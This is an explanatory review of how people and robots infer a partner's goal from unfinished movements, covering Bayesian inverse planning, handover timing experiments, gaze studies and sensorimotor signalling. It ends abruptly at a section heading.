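# Inferring a partner's goal from partial actions during real-time collaboration

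## How can a goal be inferred from an unfinished action?

Two people are laying a table without talking. Only one knows whether it is for tea or soup. The other wants to help but has only the first person's movements to go by. The first person steps towards the shelf that holds the teacups. The helper could take this as a sign of tea and fetch the milk, but the step might also be the start of a longer route to the soup bowls.

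Psychologists call scenes like this joint action. Knoblich, Butterfill and Sebanz (2011), in *Psychological Research on Joint Action*, use the term for social interactions in which two or more people coordinate their actions in space and time to change their environment. The goal is the outcome a partner is trying to bring about, such as a table ready for soup. A partial action is the part of a movement, or of a longer sequence, that an observer has seen so far. The informed partner knows the goal, and the uninformed partner has to work it out; experimenters often call them leader and follower.

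Some coordination needs no goal. Two people in rocking chairs who can see each other drift into the same rhythm, even when the chairs have different natural speeds. Knoblich and colleagues call this emergent coordination. Fetching the right crockery is planned coordination, in which each person acts on some idea of the outcome. A helper with the wrong idea may do the wrong job, even if they do it smoothly.

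The uninformed partner can make two errors. They can act on the wrong goal, for example by putting soup bowls on a table being set for tea, and someone then has to remove the bowls. Or they can wait until the goal is certain, by which time the informed partner has already fetched everything. A robot, on-screen assistant or language model that helps a person without waiting for instructions can make the same errors. Weighing one error against the other requires a probability for each goal, which has to be estimated from the partial action.

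### Inverse planning

The standard method for inferring a goal from an unfinished action is inverse planning. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum sketched the framework in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), and their *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009) gave the account that later work builds on. Planning runs from a goal to a series of movements. An observer who sees the movements can work backwards from them to the goal, provided the person moves more or less efficiently towards it.

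The observer starts with a list of candidate goals and a prior probability for each, meaning how likely that goal was before anyone moved. For each goal the observer then asks how likely the observed movements would be if that goal were the true one. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(goal | actions) = P(actions | goal) × P(goal) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all candidate goals)

The left-hand side is the observer's belief over goals at that moment. Every term also depends on the surroundings, such as where the shelves are and what blocks the way.

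The likelihood, P(actions | goal), needs a model of how people choose. Baker and colleagues use a softmax function, which makes cheap routes to the goal likely and expensive ones unlikely without ruling them out:

P(action | goal) = exp(β × value of the action) ÷ (the sum of the same expression over all the actions open to the person)

The value of an action is the negative of the expected cost of taking it and then continuing to the goal. In the mazes that Baker and colleagues used, cost meant distance, and standing still counted the same as one straight step, since a person with a goal presumably wants to reach it without delay. To get the probability of a sequence of actions, the observer multiplies the probabilities of its steps.

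The parameter β expresses how efficient the observer expects the person to be. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, describe a person with β = 0 as acting at random and one with infinite β as perfectly optimal. Useful values lie between these extremes, because at β = 0 movements carry no information about the goal, and at infinite β a single stray step would permanently rule out the true goal.

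Researchers in AI planning developed a similar idea separately. According to *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026), Ramirez and Geffner proposed in 2009 and 2010 that a goal is more likely the more closely the observed actions match an optimal or near-optimal plan for reaching it.

### The calculation for tea or soup

Suppose that at each moment the informed partner can step towards either the tea shelf or the soup shelf, and that a step towards the wrong shelf has a fixed extra cost. If β times that extra cost is about 0.41, the softmax gives a step towards the tea shelf a probability of 0.6 if the goal is tea and 0.4 if it is soup.

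Both goals start with a probability of 0.5. After one step towards the tea shelf, the product for tea is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and the product for soup is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. Dividing the tea product by their sum gives a belief in tea of 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60. After a second step, the products are 0.60 × 0.6 = 0.36 for tea and 0.40 × 0.4 = 0.16 for soup, which raises the belief in tea to 0.69. Two more steps raise it to 0.77 and then 0.84. Working in odds gives the same numbers more quickly, because each step towards the tea shelf multiplies the odds of tea by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, and each step the other way divides them by 1.5. At this rate the belief passes 0.95 only on the eighth step, by which time the person may well have picked up the cups.

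Changing the assumptions changes the speed a good deal:

| Steps seen towards the tea shelf | Belief in tea, even start | Household usually has soup (tea starts at 0.2) | First two steps serve both goals | β twice as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.96 |

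If the prior for soup is strong, soup is still the better guess after the partner takes three steps towards the teacups. That prior is reasonable if the household has soup four evenings in five, but otherwise it causes persistent errors. Priors can also come from the layout of the room. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), a system that infers goals from written descriptions of a scene, gives nearby goals a higher prior than distant ones.

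The fourth column shows a case where two goals begin with the same action. Tea and soup both need spoons, so a walk to the cutlery drawer is about equally likely under either goal. Seeing it multiplies the odds by about one and leaves the belief almost unchanged, and watching more carefully doesn't help. This problem is common in practice, and *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) gives overlapping first actions as a reason why passive observation is an unreliable way for a robot to learn a person's goal.

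The last column is for a person assumed to be more efficient. Doubling β squares the weight of each step, so two steps provide as much evidence as four did before. The helper will therefore infer a goal from too little evidence if its designer sets β too high, and will always respond late if β is too low.

### Do people judge goals this way?

Baker and colleagues compared the calculation with human judgement. Sixteen participants watched a dot move through a small maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. The animation stopped partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. Their ratings were uncertain early in a path and became more certain as more of it appeared.

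The details of participants' ratings also fit the model. In some mazes, a solid wall forced the dot to go around, and the shortest path to A was at first also the shortest path to B. Participants rated the two goals about equally likely until the dot had cleared the wall. In other mazes, the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to B. When the dot ignored the gap and went around, participants immediately rated B less likely, since someone heading for B would have taken the shortcut. The same movement led to different judgments because a better route to B was available. The softmax predicts this difference because it scores each action against the others that the person could have taken.

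Across all 99 animations, a version of the model in which goals can change midway correlated with people's ratings at 0.97, and a version with one fixed goal at 0.82. A crude rule based only on the dot's latest movement reached 0.96, so the high correlation is not strong evidence for inverse planning. Most of the paths were easy enough that almost any sensible rule gets them right. Better evidence comes from a small group of trials in which the latest step fitted A and B equally and only the earlier path distinguished them. In those trials, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B when the dot had gone round the wall, while the crude rule predicted equal ratings. People therefore seem to add up evidence over the whole path.

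Laying a table involves reaching, carrying and putting things down, which a dot can't do. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (Shah, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) extends inverse planning to a simulated body that handles blocks under gravity. In the model, the probability of a plan falls exponentially with the kinetic energy of its movements. Sixty participants saw a single action on an arrangement of blocks and chose which of two final arrangements the person was aiming for. In other trials, they saw the final arrangement and chose the first action. The model's predictions matched participants' choices with a correlation of 0.88, more closely than a planner without gravity, several distance-based rules, and an older vision-language model, ChatGPT 5.0. Participants also took longer to answer when the model gave the two options similar probabilities.

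One action from a longer sequence was enough for a usable guess, at least when participants had only two outcomes to choose between. In both studies, participants rated what they saw and had no task of their own and no partner to work with.

### Where the inference fails

Bayes' rule divides all of the probability among the listed goals, even if the partner's actual goal is missing. If the informed partner wants a vase that stands above the teacups, four steps in that direction will still bring the helper's belief in tea to 0.84, and the helper will be confident in the wrong goal. Bobu and colleagues give the example of a household robot carrying a cup. Its user keeps pushing the arm down because cups should stay close to the table, but the robot cannot represent a preference about distance from the table. An ordinary Bayesian robot would treat each push as evidence for one of the wrong objectives.

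The researchers' remedy is to estimate β together with the goal. When no goal on the list makes the person's behaviour look efficient, the estimate of β is low for all of them, and the robot can treat this as a warning that its list is incomplete. The researchers acknowledge that this warning can fail, because a wrong goal sometimes explains the behaviour quite well. For example, a person fetching the vase walks straight to that shelf, just as they would for tea. More observation would eventually show the difference, but a robot helping mid-action doesn't have time to wait for it. A simple precaution is to add a catch-all goal, "something else", under which either step is equally likely. If all three goals start at one third, the belief in tea after four steps is 0.60 instead of 0.84.

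People also make mistakes, which the softmax treats as random slips, so a stray step towards the wrong shelf has a limited effect on the inferred goal. Mistakes that come from a false belief are more misleading. A person who believes that the soup bowls are still in last year's cupboard will walk efficiently towards it, and every step will mislead an observer who knows where the bowls are now. The maze model of Baker and colleagues cannot represent this, because it assumes that the person sees the whole environment correctly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes the general point that random noise cannot account for all the ways in which people fall short of the optimum.

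Richer models of the person recover some of the lost accuracy. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) describes people as planners who look only a limited way ahead, act, and then plan again. An observer with this model can infer a goal even from a path that doubles back or ends in a failure the person cannot undo. A path may also look inefficient because the person has something to do on the way. In a further experiment by Baker and colleagues, participants came to expect a dot to stop at an intermediate point when it made a large detour through that point, and more so when it did this again from other starting places. A helper who watches one table being laid sees the detour only once, so has weaker evidence that the stop was intended.

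A helper who assumes a fixed goal adapts slowly when the partner changes goals midway. If the informed partner takes four steps towards the teacups and then decides on soup, the helper needs to see four steps in the other direction to return to a probability of 0.50. The changing-goal version of the maze model gives the person a small chance of switching after every step, so older evidence counts for less. If that chance is too large, the helper discounts useful evidence too. The helper's own behaviour can also cause a switch, which the simple calculation leaves out.

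Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps is correct only if the steps are independent once the goal is given, and people's habits make their choices depend on each other. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of someone who can walk to work by three routes and takes route A four days in a row, although route B is the shortest. The softmax model still predicts route B for the fifth day with high confidence, because it treats the daily choices as independent. Laidlaw and Dragan instead assign probabilities to whole policies, which are rules for what a person does in each situation, so that earlier choices inform later predictions. In the cooking game Overcooked, this method predicted human play far more accurately than the standard model.

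Their example takes the goal as known, but the same dependence also distorts beliefs about an unknown goal. Suppose the informed partner always walks round the table on the side of the tea shelf, out of habit. Four steps along that side reflect one choice. If that choice favours tea by 0.6 to 0.4, the belief that the goal is tea should be 0.60, but counting the four steps as separate evidence gives 0.84. A robot with a fast camera can make the error much worse if it treats every frame as a new step of the same weight.

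### How robots and AI systems infer goals now

*Inferring Human Intent and Predicting Human Action in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Hoffman, Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis, 2024) reviews about three years of robotics research and identifies three main approaches. Some robots compute a belief over goals with Bayes' rule, much as above. Others use a partially observable Markov decision process, a model in which the person's goal is a hidden part of the situation and the robot chooses its own actions while updating its belief about that goal. A growing number use a neural network trained to predict goals directly from observations, without an explicit model. Choi and colleagues, for example, trained a network on a person's arm position and the point where their gaze meets the table. It outputs a map of where the person is likely to put an object down, and the robot chooses a destination once the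 uncertainty drops below a threshold.

Bayesian models are easy to inspect and need little data, but they depend heavily on the priors and likelihoods that a researcher chooses. Neural networks can capture more complicated patterns but need large amounts of training data, which are hard to collect from people working with robots. Hoffman and colleagues describe several limits of the whole field. Most systems pick from a handful of goals and predict only the next action. "Intention" can mean anything from a point in space to a strategy, and an inference soon goes out of date because people adapt to the robot.

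Language models have changed the field since their review came out in late 2023. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI*, sort recent methods into those that prompt a language model to reason about a person's mind and those that build an explicit model of it. A main attraction of language models is that nobody has to write the list of goals by hand. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026) identifies dependence on such lists as the shared weakness of the older Bayesian methods.

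Hybrid methods keep Bayes' rule but use a language model to estimate the likelihoods. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), a person and a robot build a block structure together, and each has only their own side's view of the target. To calculate the likelihoods directly, the robot would have to model how the person would act under every possible target, which may mean solving a separate planning problem for each one. Instead, a language model proposes plausible human actions for each target and judges how well they match what the person has done, and the robot uses these judgements as the likelihoods. The robot needed fewer steps with this module than without it, but the test was a pilot with five graduate students.

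Other systems address the missing-goal problem by working without a fixed list of goals. The method in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) generates new candidate goals from what it observes, then reweights them by inverse planning. In a word-building game with lettered blocks, seeing "i" on top of "n" is enough for it to add "pink" as a candidate. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) combines observed actions with what the person says.

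Producing the right goal is still much harder than recognising it in a list. *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (2025) tested whether vision-language models could infer what the wearer of a device such as smart glasses wanted help with, using recordings from the device. On multiple-choice questions, the best model was right 84 per cent of the time and people 93 per cent. When the models had to come up with the goal themselves, they produced a relevant one only 55 per cent of the time. These were models available in October 2025, and larger ones did markedly better than smaller ones, so the figures have probably risen since.

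## When do people start to act on a partner's unfinished movement?

The people who rated dots in mazes could change their minds without penalty. Someone who has to act on a guess must also decide when the guess is good enough. Handing over an object is one of the simplest tasks for studying that decision. The receiver needs to bring a hand to the right place at about the right time, but the place becomes clear only as the giver's hand moves towards it.

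### Six cubes across a table

In *Spatiotemporal Movement Planning and Rapid Adaptation for Manual Interaction* (2013), Huber, Kupferberg and colleagues sat pairs of people opposite each other at a table 75 cm wide. The deliverer picked up six small wooden cubes, one at a time, and held each one out for the receiver to take and put down on a mark. A signal in the deliverer's headphones started each handover after an irregular pause, so the receiver could not settle into a rhythm. The pairs had no practice and no instructions about speed, and the receiver could start reaching at any time. The researchers measured the time from the lifting of the cube to the start of the receiver's reach.

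In the first experiment, the deliverers chose to hand over the cube roughly midway between the two people. Receivers began to reach after 0.23 seconds on average, although the deliverer's movement took about a second. In the second experiment, a trained deliverer always held the cube out 20 cm to one side, and nobody warned the receivers. The average rose to 0.53 seconds. In a third experiment, the position changed between left, middle and right, and the average was 0.43 seconds. Receivers clearly started later in both unusual arrangements than in the natural one, but the difference between 0.53 and 0.43 seconds could be chance.

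The figure of 0.23 seconds overstates how quickly the receivers reacted. They had already watched the deliverer reach for the cube and grasp it, so they knew a handover was coming but still had to learn where it would happen.

Receivers reacted faster with repetition only when the handover position stayed the same. Their reaction time fell by about 0.02 seconds per handover at the natural position and by about 0.04 seconds at the constant shifted position. It did not reliably change when the position varied. Six handovers were therefore enough for people to form a new expectation, as long as the deliverer kept the position consistent.

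Most receivers seem to have waited until they could reach straight for the right place, though they still set off before the deliverer's hand had arrived. If they had headed for the middle of the table at the first sign of movement and changed course when the cube went elsewhere, the change would usually have left a trace, such as a second peak in the hand's speed or an unusually long slowing at the end. Huber and colleagues found such traces in only four reaches in the second experiment and three in the third, about 4 per cent each time. They judged this by inspecting the recorded movements, so they may have missed small adjustments.

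### Reaching once the place is certain enough

To explain these results, Huber and colleagues built a model that works much like the tea-or-soup calculation, except that the unknown is a position in space. The prior is the receiver's expectation of where handovers usually happen, with some spread around it. Watching the deliverer's hand gives the receiver a second estimate, which becomes more precise as more of the path appears. The receiver combines the two estimates if they are compatible and relies on the movement alone if they conflict. The receiver starts reaching when the variance of the resulting estimate, a measure of its uncertainty, falls below a fixed threshold.

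For a single dimension, the rule for combining the estimates is:

1 ÷ combined variance = 1 ÷ variance of the prior + 1 ÷ variance of the observed estimate

Suppose a receiver reaches once their estimate of the cube's destination has a standard deviation of 4 cm, and their prior has a standard deviation of 5 cm. If the cube is heading for the expected place, the observed movement only has to narrow the destination down to a standard deviation of about 6.7 cm, because the prior supplies the remaining information. If the cube is heading somewhere else, the receiver must keep watching until the movement alone narrows it down to 4 cm, so they reach later even though the threshold is the same.

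After each handover, the model shifts the prior towards where it happened. A small error also narrows the prior, and a large one widens it. Repeated handovers in one place therefore lead to a narrow prior and faster reaching, which doesn't happen when the position keeps changing.

Unlike simpler models, this one allows the receiver to drop the prior. A receiver who always combined the two estimates would become confident too soon when the cube went to an unexpected place, and would start early and then have to correct. The receivers in the experiments started late and rarely corrected, which is good evidence against the simpler model. It is weaker evidence for the details of this one, because the researchers adjusted the threshold and the learning rates to match the reaction times. The model also doesn't explain where the threshold should be, which depends on how bad a wrong reach would be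 compared with a late one.

Other research on this point is scarce. *A systematic review of handover actions in human dyads* (Kopnarski, Rudisch and Voelcker-Rehage, 2023) found only about ten studies that met its criteria and named the receiver's planning as a gap. It mentions a small experiment in which the giver let go of the object later when the handover position varied at random, so uncertainty seems to delay givers as well as receivers.

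### When a robot delivers the cube

Huber and colleagues then replaced the deliverer with one of two robots, a humanoid or an industrial arm fixed to the table. Both robots always used the natural position. Each was tested with both a smooth motion, which sped up and slowed down gradually as a human arm does, and a standard industrial motion, which changed speed more abruptly and followed a curved path.

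| Deliverer | Handover position | Mean time before the receiver reached | Change over six handovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Natural | 0.23 s | Faster |
| Person | Shifted 20 cm, constant | 0.53 s | Faster |
| Person | Changing | 0.43 s | No reliable change |
| Humanoid robot, smooth motion | Natural | 0.47 s | No reliable change |
| Humanoid robot, industrial motion | Natural | 0.61 s | No reliable change |
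| Industrial arm, smooth motion | Natural | 0.71 s | No reliable change |
| Industrial arm, industrial motion | Natural | 0.85 s | No reliable change |

People waited at least twice as long for a robot as for a person, even though the cube arrived exactly where they would expect it. The model explains part of this delay. The robots took 1.2 seconds for each movement, and a slower movement reveals its endpoint later. The curved industrial path also points to the wrong place at first, so the receiver needs longer to recognise an ordinary handover.

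The model does not predict the extra delay with the industrial arm, or the lack of any speeding up. It can reproduce them only if the researchers make the receiver demand more certainty from the arm and switch off learning, which describes the results without explaining them. Huber and colleagues suspect that people did not update their expectations because they were unfamiliar with robots. *Optimizing human-robot handovers* similarly argues that people have no internal model for predicting a robot, so they have to react to what it does, which is harder still if the robot plans a new handover position each time. But six handovers is a short trial, and people who worked with the same arm every day might well learn to anticipate it.

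In Keenan and Dessing's (2025) *Movement Information from a Robotic Effector Influences Human Performance During Object Handovers*, 24 people in virtual reality took a peg from a simulated robot arm that moved with one of four speed profiles. Smooth profiles helped, but the benefit seemed to come mostly from the final slowing before the pick-up, not from human-like motion in general. The same people also did better when they could see earlier at what angle they would have to take the peg. When people have to act on a partner's unfinished movement, it matters a good deal how early the movement shows what they will have to do.

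### Looking early and moving early

People respond to a partner's unfinished movement with their eyes before their hands. In *Analyzing gaze and hand movement patterns in leader-follower interactions*, Cheng, Zahedi and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes and hands of 30 pairs who played a game with glasses and cubes on a table. The leader moved any one of 14 objects or stacks, and the follower then had to restore the original arrangement by moving different objects. Followers could not know in advance which object the leader would choose, yet their gaze reached it about 400 milliseconds after the leader's hand set off. That figure is the gap between two peaks in data pooled over hundreds of moves, so it describes the usual order of events more than any individual's reaction time.

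Followers were much slower to work out where the object was going. Most of their looks at its destination came just before the leader let go of it. So it is easier to recognise what a partner is reaching for than what they mean to do with it, which a helper often needs to know. For example, someone who sees a partner grasp a teacup doesn't yet know whether it is going on the table or into the dishwasher.

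Leaders could often tell early what the follower would pick up, because only one to three objects could undo a given move. Leaders looked at that object a median of 2.7 seconds before the follower touched it, while followers looked at the leader's object 1.5 seconds before the leader touched it.

Looking early carries little risk, because the eyes can move on in a fraction of a second and a mistaken glance moves nothing on the table. A reach in the cube experiments took about a second, and someone who starts reaching the wrong way gets to the right place late and may confuse their partner. It therefore makes sense to look on weak evidence but wait for stronger evidence before reaching. The game doesn't show how much longer people would choose to wait, because its rules made the follower wait until the leader had finished. It does show that an early glance at an object is poor evidence that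 someone is ready to act on their guess. A robot can likewise plan for the most likely goal, or turn a camera towards it, before moving its arm.

### Preparing before one's own part is known

People can also prepare for a joint action before they know their own part in it. In *Representing relations between individual contributions* (Friebe, Sebanz and Knoblich, 2026), two people sat side by side and each turned one block by pressing a left or a right key, so that the two blocks together matched a pattern. Two cues came before the pattern. One showed whether the partners would need the same or different actions, or gave no information. The other showed a person their own action, their partner's action or neither. The researchers scored performance as response time divided by the proportion of correct answers, so a lower score is better.

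Once people knew their own action, the cue about the relation made no difference. When they knew only their partner's action, the cue improved the score from 596 to 486 milliseconds, because they could deduce their own. For example, if the partner had to turn left and both needed the same action, their own action had to be left as well. When people knew neither action, the cue still improved the score from 640 to 611 milliseconds, even though "same" or "different" left them equally likely to need either key.

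Friebe and colleagues think that people prepared for the pair's combined actions, which the cue narrows from four possible combinations to two. A simpler possibility is that someone who knows the relation can work out their own action from either half of the pattern when it appears, which might save a little time without any joint preparation. The gain is small, but a later experiment found it again, and the cue about the relation also helped when it came after the cue about the partner.

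In another experiment, the researchers warned participants that the cues about individual actions would be wrong a quarter of the time in some blocks. Knowing the relation still helped slightly overall, but it no longer gave an extra advantage to people who had seen their partner's action. They seem to have put less effort into the deduction when the cue it relied on might be wrong. However, each experiment had only 24 participants, and the researchers later calculated that they would have needed 52 to detect medium-sized differences of this kind.

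A helper at the table can prepare in much the same way. If the partner always brings the crockery and the helper brings what goes with it, the helper can work out where both the milk and the ladle are before knowing which to fetch. As soon as the partner's goal becomes clear, the helper knows which one to get.

### What people do when the partner is hard to read

All of these experiments gave people a fairly clear view of their partner or reliable facts about the task. Chackochan and Sanguineti (2019), in *Incomplete information about the partner affects the development of collaborative strategies*, gave people much less information. Two people who could not see each other moved their hands between the same start and end points, 10 cm apart. Each had to pass through an intermediate point that the other could not see. A simulated spring linked their hands, and both had to keep its force low,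 which is easiest if they follow the same path through both intermediate points. Five pairs could only feel the force, five also saw it as an arrow on a screen, and five saw the partner's position as well.

The researchers compared the pairs' movements with two calculated strategies. In the first, a Nash equilibrium, neither person could do better by changing only their own movement, and both people pass through each point at about the same time. In the second, each person plans as if alone, heads for their own point and lets the spring pull them towards their partner's.

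After about 200 linked movements, pairs who could see each other's position had come close to the equilibrium. Pairs who could only feel the force stayed closer to planning alone, with each person leading at their own point and following at their partner's. This pattern was statistically clear only at the later of the two points, and five pairs per group is a small sample. Still, the strategy makes sense for people with poor information, because it gets them through their own point whatever the partner does, though it takes some extra force.

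Even the well-coordinated pairs may not have inferred a goal. When asked afterwards what their partner had been trying to do, participants gave no consistent answer. A simulation in which each person only predicted the partner's next movement from earlier ones reproduced the results. Over many repetitions, people can apparently learn to coordinate with a partner's movements without knowing their purpose, but a helper who sees a table being laid only once has no chance to learn this way.

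*Computational joint action* (De Vicariis, Chackochan and colleagues, 2024) extends this into a general model. Each person predicts, with some uncertainty, what the partner will do next and chooses the action with the lowest expected penalty. The paper simulates Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters can each catch a rabbit alone or catch a stag together. In this version, going for the rabbit carries a penalty of 5 whatever the partner does. Going for the stag carries a penalty of 1 if the partner joins in and 10 if not.

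If the partner goes for the stag with probability p, the expected loss from trying for it is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 10, or 10 − 9p. This is below the rabbit's loss of 5 only if p is greater than about 0.56. In the simulations, players who believed their partner was erratic settled on the rabbit, even when they could clearly see the partner's last action. They chose the stag only when they both believed the partner was predictable and had good information about the partner. At the dinner table, the equivalent of the rabbit would be something like fetching the spoons. This is a general action, one that helps under several candidate goals, so the helper can take it before knowing whether the meal is tea or soup.

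Better information does not always lead real people to coordinate. De Vicariis and colleagues repeated the spring task with 18 new pairs and placed the two points so that either order was equally good, which meant partners had to settle on one without talking. Nine of the 18 people who saw the force on a screen learned to pass close to their partner's point, compared with seven of the 18 who only felt it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some pairs kept switching order at the same moment, and others ignored each other to the end. In the fitted model, the people who learned gave more weight to what their partner had just done and less to what they had expected beforehand.

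People can benefit from a partner's movements through touch alone. In *Physically interacting individuals estimate the partner's goal to enhance their movements*, Takagi, Ganesh and colleagues (2017) linked pairs with a virtual elastic band while both people tracked the same randomly moving target. Both partners, including the more skilled one, tracked it better than they did alone. Of the four models the researchers compared, only one predicted gains for both partners. In that model, each person estimates the partner's target from the force and combines that estimate with their own view of the target. A robot that used this model helped 12 people about as much as a human partner did.

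The difference from the first spring task probably arose because people tracking the same target could use each other's movements as extra information about it. In the spring task, the partner's point mattered only because ignoring it made the spring pull harder.

### Do these findings apply to longer tasks?

These tasks are short, and few of them leave much doubt about the goal. The person receiving a cube knows that their partner will pass it and only has to work out where. A mistake delays them by a fraction of a second. Laying a table takes minutes, and fetching the wrong crockery can waste much of that time. There is no reason to expect the reaction times, or the level of certainty at which people began to reach, to be the same in longer tasks like this.

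The effect of expectation is more likely to carry over to longer tasks. Receivers reached sooner when the deliverer did what they expected, and sped up when the deliverer was consistent. Expectation should have the same effect when people watch a partner walk to the cupboard. But relying on it is riskier in a longer task. In the cube experiments, receivers could quickly see that an expectation was wrong, because the deliverer's hand was heading elsewhere within half a second. When two goals begin with the same steps, as making tea and making soup both begin with getting spoons, a wrong expectation can last much longer.

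Corrections may also be more common in longer tasks. A single reach is hard to break off without delay, whereas a longer task has natural breaks in which a helper can stop or switch to something else. People might therefore need less evidence to begin when the first step is easy to undo. None of these experiments varied the consequences of a mistake, so they cannot confirm this.

In longer tasks, the steps already completed also give evidence of what a person will do next, which a row of identical cubes does not provide. Someone who has just finished cutting out a shape may well want the glue, and a helper who has followed the work can guess this before the person moves. *Collaborative Object Handover in a Robot Crafting Assistant* (2025) describes a robot that learned when and where to hand over objects from data recorded while a human operator controlled it remotely. The robot picked up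 important parts of the operator's timing and positioning, but in a user study it collaborated much less well than the operator. An analysis of its errors showed that it needed to consider the person's gestures, gaze and body movements, as well as the task's progress and the objects' locations.

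## How do people make their goals easier for a partner to read?

In the cube experiments, receivers could use only what the deliverer's hand happened to reveal, but the deliverer could have helped by moving differently. Someone who knows the goal, and knows that a partner is trying to work it out, can exaggerate a reach or take a route that makes the goal clear sooner. Psychologists call this signalling, or sensorimotor communication. Unlike pointing or speaking, a signalling movement still serves its ordinary purpose, as when a volleyball player exaggerates a pass to the right but still passes the ball.

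### What a signal costs and what it gains

In *Human Sensorimotor Communication*, Pezzulo, Donnarumma and Dindo (2013) proposed a formal theory of when and how much people signal. They assume that partners care about the success of the joint action, not only their own part in it, so an informed partner will accept a more tiring or awkward movement if it helps the other person enough.

In this theory, signalling movements are a subset of ordinary ones. To signal a reach for the teacups, a person uses only the normal ways of reaching for them that would not also suit a reach for the soup bowls. These movements still arrive at the cups, but an observer is less likely to mistake the goal.

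In simplified form, the informed partner chooses the amount of signalling, s, that minimises:

D(s) + L(θ − P(goal | movement with signalling s))

D(s) is how far the signalling movement departs from the ordinary one. P is the informed partner's estimate of how strongly the observer will believe in the true goal, and θ is the level of belief the observer needs to recognise it. L is a penalty that is high when the belief is below θ and low when it is above θ. Signalling is worthwhile when it reduces L by more than it increases D(s).

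Suppose the helper at the table fetches the milk as soon as their belief that the goal is tea reaches 0.9. Each ordinary step towards the tea shelf multiplies the odds of tea by 1.5, so the helper needs to see six steps. The informed partner could instead swing out wide on the tea side of the room, a path that makes little sense for soup. If each wide step is four times as likely under tea as under soup, two of them raise the belief to 0.94, and the helper starts four steps sooner. If each step of waiting uses one unit of the pair's effort and the wide path takes two extra units, signalling saves them two units overall.

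The result changes if the helper already thinks tea is 80 per cent likely. Either two ordinary steps or one wide step then raises that belief to 90 per cent. The wide step saves only one step of waiting and still carries a two-unit penalty, so the informed partner should walk to the shelf without signalling.

### Grasping and tapping

Sacheli, Tidoni and colleagues (2013), in *Kinematics fingerprints of leader and follower role-taking during cooperative joint actions*, asked pairs of people to grasp a bottle-shaped object at the same moment, near the top or near the bottom. In one condition, only one person in each pair knew which. The informed partners raised their hand higher than usual when reaching for the top and kept it lower when reaching for the bottom.

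Pezzulo and colleagues fitted their theory to these movements. Ordinary reaches matched the informed partners' paths poorly, and adding signalling brought the error close to zero. The fit was best when the amount of signalling changed during the reach. Perhaps people stop signalling once they see their partner set off in the right direction. But they also have to stop exaggerating near the end to grasp the bottle properly, and the fit doesn't show which explanation is right. Because the researchers chose the amount of signalling to match the recorded paths, the theory describes how people signalled but doesn't predict how much they would.

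The theory predicts that people who signal in this way will adjust their movements to whatever else the partner might expect. In a simulation with targets on the left, in the centre and on the right, a reach to the left needed a larger and longer deviation to stand out from a reach to the centre than from a reach to the right. If people only wanted to attract attention, they could exaggerate every movement by the same amount.

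In *Strategic communication and behavioral coupling in asymmetric joint action*, Vesper and Richardson (2014) asked pairs to tap targets in synchrony, but told only one person which target came next. The informed partners lifted their hands higher between taps, and higher still for more distant targets, which made the correct target easier to tell from the others. This exaggeration disappeared when the researchers hid part of the movement from the other partner. The informed partners still knew the targets and had to reach them, so the extra height was probably meant for the other person.

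In a second experiment, people who had not taken part in the tapping predicted the targets better when the informed partners had adapted their movements in this way, so the signal did not depend on a private code between the two partners. Pairs also coordinated better when they could see each other fully, but signalling may not be the only reason. People who can see each other tend to synchronize their movements anyway, as the people in rocking chairs did, and Vesper and Richardson conclude that both signalling and this tendency contributed.

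Later work supports the idea that people adapt their movements for a partner. In *Space-time mapping relationships in sensorimotor communication during asymmetric joint action*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2024) tested 65 people and added a condition in which each person acted alone. Participants exaggerated their actions when cooperating, mainly by staying longer on the target key, and they stayed longer for more distant targets. In *Informing, Coordinating, and Performing*, Vesper and Sevdalis (2020) describe a similar adjustment among pianists. When duet partners could not fully hear each other, they raised their fingers higher, which replaced some of the missing sound with a visible cue.

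People can help a partner predict when they will act by keeping their timing regular. *The body talks* (Pezzulo, Donnarumma and colleagues) reviews an experiment in which two people tried to press buttons at the same moment without any feedback about each other. Their timing varied less than when they did the task alone, and the pairs with the steadiest timing coordinated best. People can use this strategy without knowing which alternatives their partner is considering. But regular timing would not tell a helper what the goal is, such as whether the meal is tea or soup.

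### A first step that reveals the final goal

Taps and grasps show where a hand is about to go. But a helper often needs to know the goal of a longer sequence of actions, and the first step, such as walking to the cutlery drawer, may look the same whatever the goal.

In *Joint action partners modulate the first step of an action sequence* (Dockendorff, Schmitz and colleagues, 2025), pairs of people delivered a box on a computer screen to one of two locations. One person made the first movement and the other made the second, but only the first person knew the correct location. The informed partners changed the timing of their step to show where the box should end up. The more strongly they did so, the better their partners understood and the more often the pair succeeded.

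A path that swings towards the tea shelf is evidence for tea because it would be a poor way to reach the soup bowls, but a slow walk to the cutlery drawer is equally inefficient for both meals. Timing can therefore reveal the goal only if both people connect slowness with the same meal. In a second experiment, Dockendorff and colleagues had the pairs take turns in the two roles and looked at how they settled on a shared meaning. Early attempts to communicate were key to success. A pair that starts late has fewer chances to find out what a slow or fast movement means.

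### When people stop signalling

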